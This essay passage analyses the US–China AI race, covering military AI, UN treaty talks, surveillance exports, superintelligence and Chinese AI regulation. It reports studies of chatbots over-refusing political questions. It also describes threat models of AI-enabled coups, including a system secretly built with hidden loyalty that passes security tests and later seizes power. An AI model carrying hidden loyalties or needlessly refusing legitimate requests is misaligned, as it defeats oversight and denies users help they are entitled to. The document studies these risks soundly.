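The party's desire to control the army is a reason both to adopt military AI and to restrict it. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI as a way to make up for officers whose judgement it doesn't trust, which is a reason to adopt decision support quickly. But a party that worries about officers disobeying it also has reason to worry that AI systems will. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, published 45 articles in 2018 that insisted on the human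 commander's final authority over operations that use AI, and 153 in 2025.

A newspaper can repeat a rule because officers follow it or because they don't, so the count measures the party's concern, not the army's behaviour. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a leadership eager to hand control of its weapons to software. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that centralised command may limit what the PLA can gain from decision support. A fast recommendation is of little use to an officer who must wait hours for permission to act on it. The party's control over its army is a regime control that slows the adoption of military AI, but it does so to protect the party and gives civilians no reliable protection from attack.

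China's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons places few limits on the PLA. China says it wants a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, which it defined in 2022 by five traits. The weapon must be lethal, operate with no possibility of human intervention, be impossible to switch off, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve beyond its makers' control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that the ban would cover only weapons with all five traits. A drone that hunts people on its own but has an off switch would be allowed. The ban would probably not cover any weapon that an army would want.

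### Drones in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best test of the military argument, since an authoritarian state and a democracy are using similar technology against each other. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. The service had examined captured drones, but it has an interest in showing how dangerous Russian weapons are. Even if a drone's computer can run such software, that doesn't show how often its operators let it choose targets.

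Accounts of the spread of such weapons seem to conflict. Experts told the news agency DPA in November 2026 that there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Activists say testing and use have begun, though the Los Angeles Times reports that widespread deployment has not. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. If a pilot selects a tank and the drone then follows it without further control, the drone is autonomous for the last few seconds of its flight. An observer can't tell from the wreckage whether the pilot or the software selected the tank.

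A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians in the Kherson region with small drones. Human operators controlled the drones and could see their victims on video. Human control protects civilians only if the operator is willing to hold fire, and operators have little reason to do so in an army that punishes nobody for such attacks.

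Ukraine has also built autonomy into its weapons, and it has a stronger justification than most countries because it is fighting a larger invader. Bondar's figures come from Ukrainian software for the last stretch of a drone's flight. Ukraine's armed ground robots remain firmly under human control, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Ukraine has therefore made one of the clearest gains in this field while keeping people involved in choosing targets in most cases.

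### American and Israeli practice

The main American rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people think it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. The directive was still in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in explaining its agreement with the Pentagon. Because it is an internal policy and not a statute, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

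On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth's department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy memo, Hegseth stated that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The memo also describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In a speech three days later, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that his department would treat as "operational risks". He also ordered monthly reports on how fast the department was deploying AI.

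Hegseth has a point about much of this. A program that orders spare parts doesn't need years of testing, and a soldier can die because a tool is stuck in an approval process. But Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by how quickly AI is adopted, not by how reliable it is. If officials report only how quickly they deploy a system, they have little incentive to find out whether it works.

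Hegseth sees testing and standards as slowing down the American armed forces, but the Chinese experts list the PLA's weakness in both among the reasons that China may have trouble using military AI. This doesn't prove that every American test is worthwhile, but it suggests that an army that drops testing to catch up with China would be copying a Chinese weakness.

The Pentagon has also fought with a supplier over restraint, when Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

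Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows how cursory human approval of targets can be. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. They also said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined each target independently.

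If the officers' account is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved every strike. But a 20-second check would catch few errors. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people contains about 3,700 who don't belong on it. Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and they could have made the same decision without AI. AI supplied names fast enough for the army to apply that decision thousands of times.

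The United States has used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale too. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, says the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. It also says Israeli and American forces have used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. These figures don't show how many of the strikes needed AI or how many hit the wrong people.

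### Votes at the UN and signatures in A Coruña

In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution, with 156 votes in favour, urging progress towards a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. That December the Assembly adopted a broader text on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

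On the same day the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Nine states voted no, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China. The Biden administration had criticised China in 2024 for refusing to promise that people would make all decisions about nuclear weapons, and Xi Jinping agreed to such a principle with Biden that November. Governments often vote against a UN resolution because they object to other parts of it, so a no vote doesn't show that a state plans to let software launch missiles. Still, if China had voted no as the United States did, critics of authoritarian AI would regularly cite that vote as evidence.

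The governments met again in February 2026, when 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. At the summit, 35 of them signed a non-binding declaration in favour of human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment. More signed later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, when China refused, but both refused to sign in 2026. Strained relations between the United States and its allies made some governments hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

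In October a UN resolution called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported 163 votes in favour and five against. A month later the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiations. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

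Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to the verb "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the states agreed only to "elaborate", over two years, an instrument that may or may not be binding.

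Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But according to Antena 3, diplomats interviewed by the Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines. The table compares the positions of the five most relevant states.

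| State | UN vote on negotiations, October 2026 | Geneva, November 2026 | A Coruña declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Wanted non-binding guidelines | Not signed |
| Russia | Against | Led the opposition | Not signed |
| Israel | Against | Opposed binding rules | Not signed |
| China | Not among the five against | Open to a protocol | Not signed |
| Ukraine | Not among the five against | Open to a protocol | Signed |

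China risked little by being open to a treaty, since Russia was almost certain to block one and China's own definition would ban almost nothing. This is a reason to doubt China's sincerity, but the same doubt applies to democracies that support rules in general and object to each particular one.

The Dutch defence minister said at the A Coruña summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. In such a dilemma, each side does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Some military AI fits this description well. Ukraine, for example, needs drones that survive jamming if Russia deploys them, and gains an advantage from them if Russia doesn't. But an army is better off without a weapon that often attacks its own side, whatever its enemy does, so the dilemma doesn't apply to such weapons.

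A treaty would also be hard to verify. A drone that needs human approval to strike may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which could be changed the day after an inspection. This is a serious argument against relying on a rival to keep to a treaty it has signed. It applies to democracies too, though an American or Israeli officer who sees a violation has a better chance of being able to tell a newspaper without going to prison.

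### Whether restraint follows regime type, and whether it costs wars

States did not vote along democratic and authoritarian lines. The United States and Israel voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, while China was more accommodating than the United States, at least on paper. Whether a state has advanced weapons and expects to use them predicts its vote better than its type of government does. Ukraine is a partial exception, since it signed the declaration while at war.

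Regime type matters more for what happens after an abuse. The public knows about Lavender because Israeli officers talked to Israeli journalists, and about Hegseth's policy because he announced it. No comparable reporting exists on how the PLA tests its weapons. So a count of known abuses will make democracies look comparatively worse than they are, and the lack of similar stories from China is not evidence of restraint. But exposure does not guarantee enforcement. The report on Lavender did not stop the bombing, and American courts almost never review a military strike.

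There is little evidence that fewer restraints have given any army a measurable advantage. The best figures, for Ukrainian drones, measure the benefit of better guidance, usually after a person has chosen the target. Israel's software produced far more targets than its analysts could have found by hand, but Hamas still held part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025. Russia's attacks on civilians did not bring the quick victory it expected in 2022. China has no recent combat record, and Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

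A defender of the argument can reply that the kind of war that would test it hasn't happened yet. In a war over Taiwan, both sides might fire hundreds of missiles in an hour and jam every radio link. The side whose weapons needed a remote operator's approval to strike might lose its fleet within hours, and by the time anyone had measured the other side's advantage, it would be too late to copy it. This fear is reasonable, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza don't refute it.

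But it supports a narrower policy than the one Hegseth announced. An army that expects to lose its radio links needs weapons that can work without them, and it needs to know in advance what those weapons will attack when nobody can call them back. Directive 3000.09 already allows the United States to build such weapons. Hegseth counts testing among the barriers, but testing is how the United States would find out whether the weapons are safe to use near its own ships.

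## Whether an authoritarian lead would endanger other countries

A government can use AI to repress its own people for decades without harming anyone abroad, so defenders of the danger premise have to explain how other countries would be harmed. They have suggested that China could sell surveillance technology to other governments, control the standards and infrastructure that other countries' AI depends on, coerce those countries with cyberattacks and AI-equipped forces, or build a superintelligence and dominate them permanently. Economists have good data on surveillance sales, but permanent domination, which would justify the most drastic policies, is only a forecast.

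### Surveillance for sale

Press reports from Myanmar, Uganda and Zambia had suggested that governments there were using Chinese technology for political repression, but nobody knew how common such sales were. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of international deals in facial recognition and similar systems. They began with the 1,300 sources listed in a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, but only 313 described an actual deal. They then searched for deals by every company named in those sources and by 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database, and had people check the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

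The economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, to find out whether China simply exports a lot of everything. Relative to other exporters, China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI than those other technologies to a given country.

Democracies buy plenty of surveillance AI too. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made about 18 deals with foreign suppliers, and the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5. Mature democracies made more deals with American companies than with Chinese ones (an average of 2.4 against 1.6), while autocracies and weak democracies made more with Chinese companies (2.2 against 0.8). Wealth explains part of this difference, since poorer countries buy fewer advanced technologies of any kind from America. After allowing for that, the economists found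 no link between American sales and the buyer's political system, but China was still 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies.

Neither Chinese foreign aid nor ethical restraint by US companies explained the pattern. Only three of the 23 US companies in the data had banned such sales, the first in 2018, and the pattern also appears in earlier deals, though less strongly.

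The best evidence of why countries bought Chinese surveillance AI is the timing of their purchases. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it in a given year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. They had not been buying more in the years just before, so the unrest probably prompted the purchases. They also bought more Chinese weapons in years of higher unrest, but China did not build more roads or power stations there. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

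The effects of the purchases are much less clear. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw larger declines on an index of fair and peaceful elections and unbiased media. Of the 21 that bought an above-median amount, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With only six such changes among 44 countries, a split this uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The economists think a government's decision to tighten control probably led to both the purchases and the decline, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline.

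The comparison with American exports supports that reading. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections deteriorated about as much as when they bought Chinese AI, although the estimate for American AI is far less precise. Governments intent on repression apparently buy the equipment from any willing seller, and China matters most because it sells them more of it.

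Anthropic's claim that Chinese exports have "enabled autocrats in other countries to more effectively stifle dissent" goes further than the data, which show sales and motives but not whether the systems worked. Still, a government that buys cameras in a year of protest presumably wants them to suppress dissent, and this harms people outside China without an invasion.

A country doesn't need a lead in frontier AI to export surveillance AI, so a longer American lead would do little to curb sales of the AI cameras already on the market. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare surveillance AI to pollution because the people who may lose their civil liberties are not party to the sale, and they recommend carefully designed regulation of the technology's spread.

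### Standards and infrastructure

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape its rules and norms. It also describes a separate competition between countries to supply the chips, models and data centres that the world economy runs on. It offers little evidence for either claim, though it is easy to imagine how such influence could work. If a Kenyan hospital ran on a Chinese company's servers, Beijing could threaten to cut it off during a dispute with Nairobi. A student who asks a Chinese model about Tiananmen may get no answer, even if a provider in Singapore hosts the model.

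The US government provides the clearest current case of a state using AI infrastructure as leverage, since it decides which Chinese companies may rent large amounts of US computing power in other countries. This confirms that a supplier has power over its customers, but it also gives smaller countries a reason to want suppliers from both sides. Open-weight models reduce the danger because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already copied. However, Anthropic reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

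Anthropic also warns that China could win customers with cheap, subsidised AI even if its models were somewhat worse. If so, this danger depends at least as much on price as on who has the best model, and a democracy could reduce it by offering other countries good AI they can afford.

### Hacking and military pressure

According to Anthropic, some AI capabilities matter most to whoever gets them first. Its best example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and combines them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and that month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

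This is a good argument that even a short lead can matter. An unknown flaw is useful to a hacker only until someone repairs it, so a government that finds thousands of such flaws a few months early has those months to exploit them. The advantage is temporary and depends on how quickly the victims can find and repair the same flaws.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield, and that a better benchmark score does none of this. He is right that model quality alone doesn't win wars, but his reply is less reassuring about China because manufacturing is one of its strengths. A country that already has the factories might gain more from a given improvement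 in its models than a country that has to build them.

### Rule without human enforcers

Amodei described the more extreme danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his concerns are based on his belief that within a year or two the world will face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as we do. One of his five worries is that a dictator might control them.

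In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that dependence on human enforcers has restrained autocrats because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". An autocracy that used AI instead would not face this restraint. Countries could then use the same advantage to gain power over other countries. He lists four tools: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that could break into any computer and make sense of the world's electronic communications, propaganda, and AI that makes strategic decisions. The Chinese Communist Party worries him most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies.

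The point about enforcers predates Anthropic. Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) argued that a leader who could automate repression would no longer have to pay a police force or militia, and might oppress people instead of providing for them. Police and soldiers limit a ruler because they cost money, are in short supply, and can refuse orders or change sides. Machines that did their work would remove these limits.

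A government's need for human enforcers limits repression only partly, because most enforcers obey, as did the men who shot at protesters in Iran in January 2026. But some do not. In Xinjiang, tired officials sometimes skipped the questions they were supposed to ask, and governments have fallen when troops stayed in their barracks.

The false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would still anger innocent people. This is a good objection if the autocrat uses AI to advise a human police force, but a weaker one if policing is fully automated. Anger brings down a government only if people whose work or obedience it needs act on that anger, and Amodei fears that an automated government would no longer need them. However, nobody has built an automated police force, and one would still need engineers to repair the machines and maintain the software. Those engineers would have some of the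 power to refuse that human police had before.

The argument about tyranny at home also applies abroad, because a conqueror needs people to enforce its rule. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, cites Kipling's poem about the cost of using imperial troops against local resistance, and doubts that the poem's calculation will still hold. It suggests that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. If a state could police a hostile population without sending its own citizens to die there, it would lose one of the best reasons not to occupy its neighbours. This link between robot soldiers and conquest deserves more attention than it gets, and it applies to any state with such soldiers, authoritarian or not.

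### When a lead becomes dominance

People who warn of a Chinese lead rarely define it. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while another has better robots, cheaper energy or more AI in its factories. He proposes judging any advantage by whether it works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, can spread at scale, and will outlast the next model release. Access to a model like Mythos Preview would meet some of these criteria for a few months, but first place on a coding leaderboard would not by itself meet any.

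Defenders reply that if AI systems build their own successors, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. Anthropic says that computing power leads to better algorithms, which in turn produce a durable lead, and in September Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. On this view, a lead of a few months today may decide who is years ahead later.

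In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep pace with their own projects or attack first. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is not defenseless. Both conditions might be met one day, but a lead of several months in chatbots and coding tools would not meet either.

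Anthropic's view that the competition has no finish line is hard to reconcile with the fear that whoever comes first will rule permanently. If there is no finish line, a country that falls behind can recover, so an authoritarian lead would be a serious misfortune but would not end freedom everywhere.

### Authoritarian and aggressive

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule at home does not make a state a threat abroad. It proposes judging states by whether they are aggressive, and argues that by this standard the United States is the greater danger. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after September 2001, the overthrow of foreign governments and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president, and says that China has done nothing remotely comparable. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will.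 He finds it odd that Amodei writes "worse yet" before mentioning power over other countries, since most technologies have given some countries power over others.

The historical comparison is largely fair for recent decades, and it shows that authoritarian states are not necessarily aggressive. But it does not settle whether an authoritarian lead would endanger other countries. The essay never mentions Taiwan, where a Chinese attack is most likely. China has also faced a stronger American military throughout those decades, which may explain its restraint more than its character does. Its record is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if no other country could stop it.

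A defender can add that elections and courts give a democracy some chance of correcting itself, whereas a dictator needs to persuade very few people to start a war. The essay's list of American wars shows how small that chance can be, though voters and journalists did help to end the war in Vietnam. The better case against an authoritarian lead is therefore the absence of checks, which can be argued without showing that China is unusually warlike. But this argument only works if the checks on the American side would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

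### An American superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman doubt that limits on power would survive the development of superintelligence. They warn that it would make a coup by the company, project leader or security officials controlling it far more likely to succeed. We expect soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would likewise have to put constitutional principles above the orders of its operators. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this. If no effective limits are possible, the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism".

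The enforcers argument also applies to democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how leaders in any country could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need to win over human supporters. Someone could also secretly build such loyalty into a system that passes every security test and later carries out a coup for them. If the reluctance of human enforcers is an important protection against tyranny, Americans would lose it too. Mowshowitz thinks the foundations of democracy will weaken by default, because states will no longer depend on large numbers of people to work, fight and carry out orders.

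Amodei accepts much of this. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that tools for fighting autocracies could be "turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". His remedies include limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and close scrutiny of AI companies. His best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that an American project would begin in a country with elections, courts and a free press, any of which might restrain it, while in China power is already concentrated.

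That reply justifies preferring an American lead, but it makes the preference weaker. Let *D* be the harm of unchecked power over the world, *a* the chance of it after a Chinese victory and *b* the chance of it after an American one. The harm that an American victory would avoid is not *aD* but

(*a* − *b*)*D*.

If *a* were 90% and *b* were 30%, a third of the apparent benefit of winning would disappear. Nobody knows the real values, but anyone who argues for racing on the ground that superintelligence confers absolute power can't reasonably set *b* at zero. The value of *b* also depends on a person's nationality. Brazilians can't vote in American or Chinese elections, and the US Constitution protects foreigners abroad far less than it protects Americans.

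### A Chinese lead that left other countries alone

If China built superintelligence first, kept it under control, and left every other country free to govern itself, most people in democracies would dislike the outcome. But it would be better than a catastrophe that killed everyone or a war between nuclear powers. This hypothetical separates a Chinese lead from what people fear China would do with it.

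*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman do not go that far, and they show how a government might reach the opposite decision. In their example, an American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

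The result can change if domination is less bad than extinction. Suppose a Chinese project would also carry a 10% risk of losing control. Holding back then means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Going ahead means a 10% chance of extinction, so it is better only if domination is more than about 44% as bad as extinction. If China left other countries alone, its lead would surely be far less bad than that, and the government should hold back.

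Three people who run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that simulates AI races, have become more accepting of China "winning" over the years, though they live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They were especially accepting if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states, and they judged this far better than a global catastrophe. In the game, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies, and dice help decide whether the most advanced systems turn out to be safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons that an independent specialist drew from the facilitators, in structured sessions, about 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

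Two patterns in the games influenced their view. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI and were at least as careful as those acting for the United States. The losing side also often started a conflict to stop the winner from locking in its values, even when the winner's system was safe.

The second observation is more informative than the first. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles and that even confident players may have been inaccurate. The game's careful Chinese government therefore largely reflects Western ideas about China, and the real record of Chinese labs on safety testing is much less reassuring. Fear of an enemy's permanent victory doesn't depend on knowing much about China, and one would expect it given the stakes, though a player risks nothing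 by starting a war in a game.

The agreement is the least plausible part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China from breaking its promise once it had the stronger system. Each side would need technical safeguards built into the other's AI and inspectors to verify them, which would require unprecedented cooperation on the most secret technology either country has. The two sides would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China refused to let Western countries build comparable systems, those countries might have to rely on Chinese systems that censor what China censors.

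A defender of the danger premise can fairly say that a promise nobody can enforce is no protection, and that this is why China should not be allowed to get so far ahead. The Chinese government cannot enforce American promises either, which is a particular problem since Amodei hoped his entente strategy would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

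## Whether rules slow the country that has them

People who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI usually assume that Chinese developers work without rules. David Sacks made that assumption when he attacked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. For nearly a year and a half before that, Chinese companies had needed government approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and no American law required anything similar.

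### Approval before release

China has no single AI law. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes a patchwork of sector rules and technical standards. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that developers must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing such a service. They must also use lawful training data and retrain models that produce illegal content.

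The CAC can take down a service that skipped the filing, and prosecutors have charged the founder of one service, Alien Chat, over pornographic content its AI generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Since January 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Law has also allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*.

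These rules have not kept companies out of the market. Pan and Xu count 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025. The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). These figures don't show how long developers waited or how many gave up. But *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that now make highly capable models.

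A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes the tests in detail. It has been in force since November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard's text as published by the State Administration for Market Regulation, requires a developer to sample each source of training data before and after collecting it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must leave out the whole source. Further tests cover the remaining data and the finished model.

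| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
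| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test requires a model to answer questions on topics including China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by having the model refuse anything political. The developer also has to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it every week, and update the test questions every month.

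The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, not compulsory, though officials use it when they assess filings. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translated the standard and doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

### Whom the rules protect

Most of the 31 risks could also appear in a democracy's rules. Nine are types of discrimination, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. Five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The remaining eight come under "socialist core values". These include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, but also subverting state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image.

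Those eight get the most attention. The developer needs at least 200 forbidden keywords for each of them and 100 for each type of discrimination, but none for privacy or reputation. Enforcement has similar priorities. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams auditing language models focused strongly on the models' answers to politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, the CAC reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

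Even so, some of the rules protect users. A developer needs people's consent to train on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. It must take users no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on what they type. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that strengthened the draft's protections for children but relaxed several of its other provisions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

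On paper, the standard is even stricter about privacy than about politics. It allows up to 4% unacceptable material in the training data sampled for checking by hand, but requires consent or another legal basis for every sampled item that contains personal information. No company could ask everyone named on the web pages it scrapes for consent, so developers presumably rely on an exception in Chinese privacy law that allows reasonable use of information that is already public.

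China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights that many Americans lack. If a company uses software to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. Since June 2025, separate rules on facial recognition have required businesses to offer another way to verify identity where one exists, and have banned the technology in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Those rules exempt companies that process facial data to develop the technology or train algorithms, so they put little burden on developers.

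The state is largely exempt from these rules. Under the privacy law, an agency can process personal information without consent when its legal duties require it, and it does not have to tell the person if doing so would interfere with those duties. Cameras in public places are lawful if they serve public security. The standard for generative AI covers services offered to the public, so it appears not to cover a model that a police bureau runs for its own officers.

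China's legal protections for individual rights restrict companies much more than officials. An American company that asks for weaker privacy rules to match its Chinese competitors is asking for a freedom that, at least formally, those competitors don't have.

### What political controls do to a model

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton measured the effect of political controls by asking nine language models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question 100 times.

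When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter. Some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American ones, so the two ranges overlap, unlike those for refusals.

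Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. Censored Chinese text in the training data would make the models refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology would make the Chinese models do badly on harmless questions too, but on 30 less sensitive topics the gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one tested in a version from before the 2023 rules, although its academic origins might explain its fewer refusals too.

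Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but Ryan and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models.

These controls also affect American models. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, nearly all American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping. Two models, from Google and xAI, refused no requests, so nobody was forcing the others to refuse.

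Censorship seems to do Chinese models little harm outside politics. The rule on data sources could do more harm, because the standard counts a whole web domain as one source. If 6% of a site with a million pages were unacceptable, the developer would have to give up the 940,000 harmless pages too. That could be a serious loss if officials enforced the rule strictly. But according to Anthropic, executives at the leading Chinese labs cite a shortage of chips when they explain why they may fall further behind.

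### Safety tests that few Chinese labs publish

None of the 31 risks in the standard mentions hacking, biological weapons or people losing control of an AI system. A model could therefore pass every test in the table and still help someone make a nerve agent.

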